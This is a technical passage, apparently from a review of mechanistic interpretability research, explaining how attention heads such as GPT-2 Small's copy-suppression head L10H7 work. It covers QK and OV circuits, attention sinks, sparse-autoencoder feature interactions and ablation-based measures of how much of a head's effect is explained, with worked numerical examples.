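Testing a head for known relations can find only the relations on the list, so Elhelo and Geva add a second procedure to find other functions. For each head, it picks the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV circuit stretches most, and collects the five tokens that the head promotes most for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then describes any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps weeks to months and months to years. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80% of the cases they checked. But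 the procedure looks only at tokens that a head promotes, so it would miss the main effect of L10H7, which is to suppress tokens.

### Splitting the matrix into directions

Several later studies use a finer unit than the whole matrix. The singular value decomposition rewrites W_OV as a sum of at most 64 terms:

W_OV = Σₖ σₖ wₖ rₖᵀ

Each term has a direction rₖ that the head reads, a direction wₖ that it writes, and a strength σₖ. Multiplying wₖ by the unembedding gives a list of tokens for each term. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 paper on how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt, uses singular vectors in this way and focuses mainly on two GPT-2 heads, L10H7 and L11H10.

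For these two heads, a list of tokens alone doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses them, because reversing the signs of both rₖ and wₖ leaves W_OV unchanged. One also has to know what the head reads. *Beyond Components* (2025) provides this for directions related to gender by giving, next to each list of tokens, the direction's average activation on prompts that call for "he" and on prompts that call for "she".

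Lists of nearest tokens can also miss part of what a direction represents. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) points this out for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A direction that stands for a red apple may be labelled just "apple" or just "red" if the list of concepts has no entry for both together. The paper's method instead describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few related concepts.

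*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the QK circuit as well. In this account, information passes between two tokens only if they match a pair of QK directions and the source token also lines up with a direction that the OV circuit reads.

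## How the head chooses where to look: reading attention from the weights

L10H7 can suppress a token only if it attends to that token, which depends on the QK circuit. McDougall and colleagues read this circuit from the weights with a second table of token pairs. This table takes more care to build than the output table because it needs a vector for the destination as well as the source.

### A table of queries and keys

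In "All's fair in love and", L10H7 could build its query from the "and" at the destination or from the predicted "love". A query built from "and" will match other occurrences of "and", but copy suppression requires a query built from "love".

McDougall and colleagues therefore use a token's unembedding vector as the query. This is the direction in the stream that raises the token's logit, so it is roughly what a confident prediction of that token looks like. For the key they use the effective embedding, as in the output table. The scores for all pairs of tokens are

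N = W_U W_QK E

The row for "love" gives the score of every possible source token when the model predicts "love" and nothing else. If the head attends to whatever token the model predicts, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row.

It is the largest for 95.72% of tokens, compared with about one in 50,000 expected by chance. This test is stricter than the top-ten test used for the output table.

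McDougall and colleagues scaled all queries and keys to the same length to imitate layer normalisation. The table therefore shows which token the head prefers, but not how confident a prediction must be to attract its attention. (On real text the query also contains much more than one prediction, and a single unembedding vector reproduces the head's attention only in part.)

### Is the head just matching similar vectors?

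A simpler explanation could account for the 95.72%. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so "the next token is love" and "this token is love" start out as the same vector. A head that attends to any source resembling the position it attends from might pass the test without responding to predictions.

To check this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with effective embeddings on both sides. A head that matches similar vectors should do very well on this version. They also ran both versions on L3H0, a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier occurrences of the current token. The table gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is the highest score.

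| Head | Query is the predicted token | Query is the token at that position |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 64 to 79 |
| L3H0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns. A median rank of 64 to 79 is still in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, so L10H7 matches the current token to some extent, but it matches predictions far better. Most other heads match neither. For the Name Movers, the best median rank with any choice of inputs is 561.

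Using raw embeddings as keys worsens L10H7's median rank from 1 to 166, even though they are nearly the same vectors as the unembeddings used as queries. This further suggests that the head has learned to translate between two different codes, one for predicted tokens and one for tokens already in the text.

An unembedding vector is an idealised query, so McDougall and colleagues also gave L10H7 a query that the model itself produces, the vector that a Name Mover in layer 9 writes when it attends to a name. The copied name's median rank among 141 names was 1, compared with 30 or worse for most other heads in layers 10 and 11.

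### L1H5, a head that avoids its own token

Another head in GPT-2 Small, L1H5, attends to words in the same category as the current word. From "cat" it attends to "dog" and "horse", and from "Monday" it attends to "Tuesday". It doesn't attend to the current word itself or to other copies of it. If the text has no other word in the category, the head attends to the first token.

A short research project in 2025 traced this behaviour to the weights. It began with prompts of shuffled colours, animals, numbers and feelings, and marked which words each word should attend to. Each head's score was the negative logarithm of its attention to the marked words, averaged over the prompt. L1H5 had a uniquely good score.

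The next step was to find out which of layer 1's four inputs the head uses: the token embeddings, the position embeddings, the first attention layer's output or the first MLP's output. Mean-ablating the position embeddings or the attention output barely changed the score, but the token embeddings and the MLP output both mattered. The head's input is therefore close to a fixed vector for each token, the sum of its embedding and the first MLP's output.

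The query-key table uses the same vectors on both sides and covers the whole vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring tokens in the row for "red" are variants of green, blue, yellow and white, and do not include "red" or its capitalised forms. Across many pairs of tokens, the average score peaks at a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and falls for closer matches, although few pairs are that similar.

### Splitting the matrix in two

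It is odd that a single matrix can favour similar tokens but not identical ones. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which gives the same score when query and key swap places, and a skew-symmetric part T, for which swapping them reverses the sign:

S = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ) / 2,  T = (W_QK − W_QKᵀ) / 2

The skew part T contributes nothing to a token's score with itself. Because xᵀTx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀTx = xᵀTᵀx = −xᵀTx = 0. In L1H5, the symmetric part alone reproduces both the grouping by category and the self-avoidance.

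How much of a head's QK matrix is symmetric depends partly on how the model was trained. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that models trained to predict the next token have less symmetric QK matrices than models trained to fill in missing words from both sides. Even in next-token models, though, most heads are more symmetric than a random baseline. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, found this for between 76% and 99% of the heads in each of 14 such models, with 9,512 heads examined in total.

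A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions pₖ, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λₖ, its eigenvalue. The score between two tokens is a sum over these directions:

xᵀSy = Σₖ λₖ (pₖ · x)(pₖ · y)

A direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers the attention score between two tokens that fall on the same side of zero along it, and raises the score between two tokens on opposite sides. A token is always on the same side as itself, so such a direction can only lower the token's attention score with itself.

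### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the first number of each vector encodes the word's category and the second distinguishes members of the same category. "Red" is (2, 1), "blue" is (2, −1) and "dog" is (−2, 1). S has eigenvalue 1 along the first axis and −1 along the second, so the score for two words is the product of their first numbers minus the product of their second numbers.

The score of "red" with itself is 4 − 1 = 3, with "blue" it is 4 + 1 = 5, and with "dog" it is −4 − 1 = −5. The table shows the effect of changing the negative eigenvalue. It omits the usual division by the square root of the head size, and its attention weights assume the text contains only these three words, with "red" last.

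| Second eigenvalue | Red with red | Red with blue | Red with dog | Attention from red to itself | Attention from red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | −5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 73% | 27% |

"Dog" gets almost no attention in any row, so the grouping by category survives while the self-avoidance disappears.

We now add a skew part to the original matrix, with 0.5 in the top right corner and −0.5 in the bottom left. The score from "red" to "blue" falls from 5 to 3, the score from "blue" to "red" rises from 5 to 7, and the score of "red" with itself stays at 3. "Red" now divides its attention equally between itself and "blue". So the skew part can change how much a token attends to itself, but only by changing its scores to other tokens.

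### What the negative eigenvalues explain

The L1H5 project reported that 33 of the symmetric part's 64 eigenvalues are negative and offered this as the structural basis of self-avoidance. O'Desky corrects the count, noting that the matrix has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, 64 positive and 64 negative, and that the project counted only the 64 largest in magnitude. All 9,512 heads O'Desky examined have the same even split, including heads with no known tendency to avoid their own token.

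O'Desky proves that this follows from how attention heads are built. A token's score with itself is the dot product of its query and its key, and any dot product is a difference of two squared lengths:

q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

With a head size of 64, the first term supplies 64 positive directions and the second 64 negative ones, unless the query and key weights overlap in an unusual way. The size of the negative eigenvalues and how far the token vectors lie along their directions could explain why L1H5 in particular avoids its own token, but the number of negative directions can't. Training affects the size of the eigenvalues. By O'Desky's measure, the negative eigenvalues outweigh the positive ones in 29.2% of GPT-2 Small's heads, and the reverse holds in 36.8%.

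The project also tested its explanation by multiplying all the negative eigenvalues by a constant and recomputing the table. With a constant of 1.1, self-avoidance grew stronger. With constants of 0 and −0.5, tokens attended to themselves more, but words of the same category still attended to one another.

The first half of that result would hold for any head. A token's score with itself is Σₖ λₖ (pₖ · x)², so shrinking the negative eigenvalues can only raise it. The second half is more informative because it shows that category matching doesn't depend on the directions that cause self-avoidance. A stronger test would compare L1H5 with other heads and measure how much of each token's self-score comes from directions with negative eigenvalues.

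The account of L1H5 is also much narrower than the one of L10H7. The categories in the prompts were hand-picked. All the evidence is about attention, so it doesn't show what L1H5 writes when "cat" attends to "dog", or whether the model's predictions depend on that output.

### Position as an input

Unlike L1H5, many heads use position to determine where to attend. The simplest case is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and supplies the information that induction heads need. GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 learned position vectors to each token, so the obvious mechanism would be for the query at position 50 to match the vector for position 49.

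GPT-2 Small doesn't rely on this. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten gives the ten neighbouring tokens in each group identical position information, yet the model's output and the attention of its main previous-token heads (L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11) hardly change. Performance starts to break down only when the groups contain about 50 to 100 positions.

A head can read only the current and earlier positions, which gives the model another source of information about token order. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to every position they can read, so their output carries information about position. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11, even with the original position vectors in place.

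L2H2 attends to the previous token by combining three effects. Its raw scores rise towards later positions, the causal mask removes all future positions, and the head gives lower scores to tokens that match the current one, much as L1H5 does. Suppose that at the fifth token the raw scores for positions one to six are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and that the penalty for matching lowers the current token's score by 3. The mask removes position six and the penalty reduces position five to 2, so position four has the highest score and receives 59% of the attention.

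This explains why the early previous-token heads have somewhat blurred attention patterns. L4H11 is far more precise because it combines the signals that several earlier heads write to the residual stream. It still has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row, as expected if those signals rely on avoiding matches.

An intervention on L4H11 tests whether its attention can affect the model's output. When a prompt gets GPT-2 to repeat the phrase "ninja turtle pirate", the model predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that "pirate" seems to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises "pirate" to 65% and lowers "turtle" to 26%. Because the head's output is doubled, the result shows that the head can influence the prediction but doesn't measure how much it normally contributes.

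### When nothing matches

L1H5's fallback to the first token is an attention sink, a resting state that many heads share. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how GPT-2 Small produces it.

The explanation involves biases, which the equations so far have left out. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to every query and every key. With these biases, b_Q and b_K, the score before scaling has four terms:

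(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ) + b_Q · b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source, so they cancel in the softmax. The third depends only on the source, so it raises or lowers that source's score by the same amount for every destination. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term is much larger for the first position than for any other.

They traced its size to the first MLP, which turns the position vector for position one into a vector with three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. In most layers, the query bias and the key weights respond most strongly to those three entries.

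To test this mechanism, they altered the model and ran it on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the attention from the second half of each passage to the first position, averaged over all heads except those in the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
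| Give position one the position vector of position two | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions one and two | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Set the key weights for the three large entries to zero | 36.7% |
| Set the key weights for three random entries to zero | 56.3% |

The sink depends on the first position and hardly at all on which token is there. The explanation is incomplete because almost half of the sink remains without query biases, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

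It also doesn't carry over directly to other models, since many have sinks without query biases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in larger models, sinks appear after a layer in which the first token's vector suddenly grows and takes on nearly the same direction whatever the text. The paper attributes sinks to this change rather than to the softmax, though its intervention on the change weakened the sink without removing it.

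Researchers still disagree about the purpose of sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that the first position is a null option for heads with nothing to attend to, and another that the model stores information there to retrieve later. It also notes that a gate on a head's output removes the reason for having a sink by letting the head write nothing, which fits the first view better.

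The sink acts as a threshold for every other source. Suppose the first position has a score of 8 and the earlier "love" has a score of 5. "Love" then gets about 5% of the attention, even if it outscores every other word in the text. If a more confident prediction raises its score to 10, it gets 88%. McDougall and colleagues left biases out of their main table because biases barely change how tokens rank against one another. The 95.72% therefore measures how L10H7 ranks words, not whether the top-ranked word outscores the sink.

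## What the head's inputs contain on real text

The two weight tables are computed as if L10H7 read only one predicted token at the destination and one plain token at the source. On real text, the vectors at both positions also contain whatever else the first ten layers have written. McDougall and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping only the component of each vector that the tables use, and much of the head's attention disappeared.

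They use projection, which splits a vector into a part parallel to a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it. For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the parallel part is (3, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 4).

### Reducing the key to a plain token

McDougall and colleagues returned to the 5% of completions where the head helps most. In each text, they picked the two tokens that receive most of the head's attention, excluding the start marker. They kept only the part of the head's key input that lies along each token's effective embedding and recomputed the attention.

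In the unmodified model, these tokens receive an average attention weight of 0.21. The projection lowered the weight by a median of 0.09, and by at least 0.19 for a quarter of the tokens. The effective embedding is therefore a poor substitute for the real key, even though it works well for ranking tokens.

A second substitute, which McDougall and colleagues call the context-free residual state, did better. They ran the model with each token attending only to itself and the start marker, so that it passed through ten layers without any information from other words, and took the vector that reached L10H7. With this vector as the key direction, the median change shrank to −0.06. Some of what the effective embedding misses therefore comes from further processing of the token itself, and much of the rest probably comes from the surrounding words.

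### Reducing the query to a predicted token

The same test on the query side kept only the part of the query input along the unembedding of the attended token. Attention again fell sharply in many cases.

To measure the effect on the model's predictions, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's whole attention pattern so that each source token's score depended only on the destination vector's component along that token's unembedding. They left the OV circuit unchanged. This version recovered just 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence against mean ablation.

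The 95.72% from the query-key table is compatible with this low figure because it measures only how words rank against one another. In an invented example, the first number of each vector stands for the predicted token, the second stands for everything else, and the score is a plain dot product. The destination vector is (2, 3) and the vector at "love" is (2, 1), so the score is 4 + 3 = 7. If the first position, where the head attends by default, has a score of 5, "love" gets 88% of the attention. If only the predicted-token part of the query is used and the first position's score stays at 5, the score of "love" drops to 4 and its attention to 27%, even if it still outscores every other word.

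The worst failures often involved names and similar words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the reduced version did. McDougall and colleagues made two changes in response:

- They projected the query onto the unembeddings of all tokens related to the source token, using the same rules for relatedness as in their analysis of the head's output.
- They learned a scaling factor and a bias for every token in the vocabulary and applied them to that token's attention score.

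Together the two changes raised the recovered share to 61% on text not used for fitting. Without separate figures for the two changes, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better idea of what the head reads and how much from fitting. The fitted part is large, with two numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, or roughly half the number of weights in the head.

The better-known figure, 76.9%, comes from a test that is more lenient on this point because it keeps the head's own attention weights for strongly predicted tokens.

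McDougall and colleagues draw two conclusions from the 61% that are hard to reconcile. They write that the figure clearly shows the head has other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 cases (out of 6,000) where the divergence from the original model was at least 0.1, the head attended most to a capitalised word, and from this they infer that the projection misses some copy suppression, not that the head is doing a different task. The high share of capitalised words fits that reading, because names are often copied. It would fit equally well if the head had a separate preference for names, whether or not the model predicts them.

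### The unexplained part of the query

The IOI sentences allow a closer look, because there the researchers know which heads make the prediction. L10H7 attends more to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. If x is the vector at the destination, y the vector at the correct name and y′ the one at the repeated name, the difference in score before scaling is

Δs = xᵀ W_QK (y − y′)

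Like any of the head's attention scores, Δs splits into one term for each pair of components. As copy suppression predicts, the largest terms pair the two layer-9 Name Movers, L9H6 and L9H9, on the destination side with the first MLP on the source side.

McDougall and colleagues then split each Name Mover's output into a part along the correct name's unembedding and a perpendicular part. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the difference in score. But it covers 767 directions and the parallel part covers only one, so the result is less damaging to the explanation than it seems.

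Two interventions confirm that these heads drive the attention. McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' contribution to L10H7's input with the Name Movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. L10H7's preference for the correct name shrank to an average of 0.08, and L11H10's shrank to 0.0006. The researchers also added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the input of L10H7's query. Attention to the correct name rose with the scale, whether they added the whole output, only the parallel part or only the perpendicular part.

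On ordinary text, the researchers compared two versions of the query for each attended token, one with only the parallel part and one with only the perpendicular part. The losses of attention in the two versions were correlated. There were few cases where keeping only the parallel part removed nearly all the attention and keeping only the perpendicular part removed almost none. Such cases should be common if the head often attended to tokens for a reason unrelated to their being predicted.

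That scarcity is better evidence than the correlation. Some correlation would appear in any head, because a token with 60% of the attention can lose far more than a token with 5%, whichever part we remove. The sample is also biased towards the hypothesis, since it consists of the completions where the head is most useful, and copy suppression is already known to be common there.

The perpendicular part therefore doesn't refute copy suppression, because it comes from the same heads that predict the copied token and seldom drives attention by itself in this sample. But McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what it represents. Some of it may consist of directions for related words. Until someone identifies it, a reader who applies the logit lens to the destination can guess which token L10H7 will attend to, but not how strongly.

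### Pairs of sparse autoencoder features

Splitting the query into "the predicted token" and "everything else" is crude. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) offer a finer split. In terms of features, the destination and source vectors are

xᵢ = Σₘ zₘ fₘ + b + e,  xⱼ = Σₙ yₙ fₙ + b + e′

where the f are feature directions, zₘ and yₙ are the features' strengths at the two positions, b is a constant vector, and e and e′ are what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into the attention score of a head of size d gives

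sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ yₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ) / √d + terms that contain b, e or e′

Here is how "and" might attend to "love", with invented features. The pair weight is the expression in brackets divided by √d.

| Feature at "and" | Feature at "love" | Product of strengths | Pair weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token is "love" | Token is "love" | 2 × 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Next token is "love" | Abstract noun | 2 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
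| Inside a proverb | Token is "love" | 1 × 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Inside a proverb | Abstract noun | 1 × 1 | −1 | −1 |

The pairs add up to 9.5. If the head's actual score is 10, the constant and the errors make up the other 0.5. A feature such as "inside a proverb" would belong to the perpendicular part of the query and would be named in this breakdown.

The main practical difficulty is the number of feature pairs. A public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features per layer, so one head has about 600 million possible pairs. Only the features active on a given text count, but 50 active features on each side still produce 2,500 terms. Friedman and colleagues also face this problem when they turn such pairs into rules.

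In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the pair weights to find features that steer attention in three open models (two sizes of Google's Gemma-2, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). For each head, they scored every feature against every other and applied softmax, as if the features were tokens. They called a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to just ten features. They called a feature a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their simulated attention.

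They then removed flagged features while the models ran on real prompts. For comparison, they removed an unflagged feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the flagged query feature changed the head's attention more in at least 93% of pairs, and its effect was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large, depending on the test. For key features, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times as large. The weights evidently pick out features that matter for attention, but these ratios don't show how much of any head's score the features explain.

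They also found that, in most layers of Gemma-2, features corresponding to a recognisable group of output tokens took less part in attention than other features did. If GPT-2 Small is similar, a test of L10H7 that examines the query only through unembedding vectors would miss a good deal.

### Feature interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It separates the input at each of the two positions into features, a constant and an error, so the full score before softmax is the sum of nine groups of terms.

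A model of this size has many heads, so they first need to find the ones that matter for a given step. They do this with a quantity called the head loading. For a source feature of strength y and direction f, and a feature of strength z and direction g in the next layer at the destination, the loading of a head is

loading = y z (gᵀ W_OV f) × A

where A is the head's attention weight from destination to source. Suppose y is 3, z is 2 and the expression in brackets is 0.5 for each of two heads. If one head has an attention weight of 0.8 and the other 0.1, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.3. The first head carries most of the information, so its attention is the one to explain.

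One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible combine two broad matches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. In the textbook explanation of ordinary induction like this, the head makes a narrower match, to the earlier "Aunt". When the researchers removed only the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

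With "Aunt Mary Sue", two interactions contributed to the attention. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, with only weak cross terms. The query-side constant also raised attention to names of any kind, so these heads favour names whatever the current word is. A similar constant in L10H7 could explain the capitalised words in its failure cases.

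Another prompt asks whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected it to.

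The method explains scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues have to look for important inhibiting effects by hand. On one multiple-choice question, error terms kept them from tracing how the model recognised the correct answer. They also label heads by their role on a single prompt and expect the same heads to do other things elsewhere. This is a much narrower aim than explaining L10H7 on all text.

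*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar account of a head that helps a model get from "large" to its opposite, "small". Features for "large" and "opposite" dominate on the key side, and the listed query feature responds to large quantities.

### Contrastive covariances

An autoencoder's features may not be the ones that a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work directly with the head's queries and keys instead. They choose a property and collect pairs where query and key match on it and pairs where they don't, with everything else held equal. They then average the product q kᵀ over each group and subtract:

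ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Whatever the two groups share cancels out in ΔC. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions in query space and key space that encode the property, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

In a hypothetical head of size two, the first number encodes category (1 for fruit and −1 for animal), and the second number is unrelated to category. The queries are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and every key has 2 as its second number.

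| Pairs | Average of q kᵀ, first row | Average of q kᵀ, second row |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Different category | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Difference | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

The unrelated 2 disappears, and the only entry left pairs the first number of the query with the first number of the key.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads that they trained to find an item by two hidden properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. When they swapped the recovered coordinates of two items, all of the attention moved from one item to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them together and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each.

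They next studied Llama 3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up one dimension. Swapping coordinates along these dimensions moved much but not all of the attention to an item of another category, so these heads also use other information. In prompts that place objects in labelled boxes, heads found the right box partly from the order of the pairs (two or three dimensions) and partly from the object's identity (nine or ten). Swapping both moved most of the attention.

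The method also splits each attention score into a part for each known property and a remainder. McDougall and colleagues similarly separated the predicted token's direction from the rest, but they assumed the direction, while Lee and colleagues estimate it from the head's behaviour. The method still requires someone to know which property to look for.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

A third approach needs neither an autoencoder nor a chosen property. It applies to the QK matrix the decomposition that other researchers have used on the OV circuit:

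W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ) / √d

Each term is large only if the destination vector lies along uₖ and the source vector lies along vₖ. In this invented example with three terms, the score before division is 5.9.

| Singular value σₖ | Destination along uₖ | Source along vₖ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

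The smallest singular value supplies nearly the whole score, because both vectors lie strongly along its directions.

Every matrix has singular vectors, so they needn't correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when these vectors do. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head that had to attend whenever one feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also proved that, in a setting like this, the best possible matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors match the two features exactly if the full set of features spreads evenly in all directions.

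For uneven features, their proof guarantees approximate alignment only when a measure of unevenness is below 0.5. Using autoencoder features as a proxy, they estimate that this measure is between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that model. In their simulations, though, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75 at levels of unevenness close to GPT-2's highest.

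They tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If a head responds to a few features, a few singular vectors should account for its preference for one source over the others. On an IOI prompt in Pythia-160M, the heads typically needed only one to four singular vectors. Rotating the singular vectors at random removed the effect, so it doesn't come from a few large singular values alone. In GPT-2, most heads also needed only a small number over 128 IOI prompts.

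These counts can make a head look simpler than it is, because Franco and colleagues count the fewest terms whose sum reaches the full preference, and terms can be negative. If the contributions are 6, 4 and −5, the total is 5. The first term alone reaches it, so the count is 1, although the other two are almost as large in magnitude.

### What remains to be done for L10H7

None of these studies identifies the contents of L10H7's query. Franco and colleagues come closest, since they decompose the attention of GPT-2 heads on the IOI task, but they count directions and leave the question of what each one represents outside their scope. (A "layer 10, head 7" does appear in their list of Pythia heads. It is a Name Mover in a different model.)

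The methods could separate the two explanations for why the head attends to capitalised words. Researchers could use the public GPT-2 autoencoders to split L10H7's score into terms for pairs of features, on the 39 cases where the projection failed and the head attended most to a capitalised word. Large terms between features for a predicted name and features for the same name in the text would support copy suppression. A large term between the query's constant part and features for names in general would suggest a preference for names that doesn't depend on the prediction. A contrastive test could compare names that the model predicts with names that it doesn't, to estimate the direction that signals a prediction without assuming that this direction is the unembedding.

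## Measuring how much of the head has been explained

Nobody has identified everything in L10H7's query, but McDougall and colleagues were still able to measure how much of the head's effect would remain if it did only copy suppression. Their copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) removes everything the head does except copy suppression, whereas an ordinary ablation removes one behaviour and measures the damage. The 76.9% figure comes from CSPA.

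### What the ablation keeps

The head's output at destination i is a sum with one vector for each source j:

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The ablation edits these vectors as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record every rᵢⱼ, with the head's real attention weights Aᵢⱼ.
2. Attention half: apply the logit lens at the destination and rank the source tokens by how probable each one is as the next token. Keep the vectors from the top 5% of sources and replace all the others with their averages.
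3. Output half: from each vector that is left, keep only the part that lies along the source token's own unembedding, and only if it is negative.
4. Send the result straight to the unembedding and compare the model's predictions with the original ones.

If uⱼ is the source token's unembedding vector, scaled to length 1, then step 3 replaces rᵢⱼ with

min(0, rᵢⱼ · uⱼ) uⱼ

Suppose a long document ends with "All's fair in love and". The numbers in this table are invented.

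| Source token | Among the 5% most strongly predicted? | Head's output along the token's own unembedding | What the ablation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | Yes | −1.5 | −1.5 along "love" |
| war (from an earlier sentence) | Yes | +0.2 | Nothing |
| document | No | −0.3 | An average vector |

The vector from "love" may also have large components in other directions, and the ablation deletes those too. For each source, the ablation keeps only one of the 64 dimensions the head can write to.

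### From divergences to a percentage

McDougall and colleagues measure the damage as the KL divergence between the original predictions and the altered ones, averaged over OpenWebText. They compare it with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (average divergence under CSPA) / (average divergence under mean ablation)

The score is 100% if the ablation changes nothing and 0% if it does as much damage as losing the head's specific output altogether. For example, invented averages of 0.0231 for CSPA and 0.10 for mean ablation give a score of 1 − 0.0231/0.10 = 76.9%.

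The same two averages could come from two positions in a text as different as these:

| Position | Mean ablation | CSPA | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.0362 | 81% |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Average divergence | 0.10 | 0.0231 | 76.9% |

At the second position, copy suppression explains none of the head's effect. This barely lowers the score, because the effect there is small and the formula divides one average by another. Averaging the two percentages instead would give only 40%.

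Real explanations can also have good averages that hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the 26-head explanation of the IOI task in GPT-2 Small on a million pairs of sentences. For each pair, the explained parts ran on one sentence, while the rest of the model used activations from the other. The divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the explanation become active in romantic contexts. Their test is harsher than the explanation's original test because it mixes sentences with different places and objects.

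They also worked out how much data a worst-case figure requires. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Such a bound would be easy to compute for L10H7, and it would give information about near-worst cases that an average can't.

### The results for L10H7

The two halves of the ablation work independently, so McDougall and colleagues also tested each one alone.

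| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both halves | 76.9% |
| Output half only | 81.1% |
| Attention half only | 95.2% |
| Both halves, on the 1% of completions where mean ablation does most damage | 88.1% |

The output half alone loses 18.9 points and the attention half alone loses 4.8. Together they lose 23.1, almost the sum. Most of the unexplained effect therefore lies in what the head writes. Some of it is probably the suppression of related words, which the output half deletes.

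The 95.2% means that nearly all of the head's effect comes through tokens that the model already considers likely. But in a document of 1,000 tokens, the filter keeps 50 sources, far more than the one or two words that are plausible guesses at a given point.

Copy suppression explains a larger share of the head's effect on completions where that effect is larger. The overall score is a weighted average, so the other 99% of completions must together score below 76.9%.

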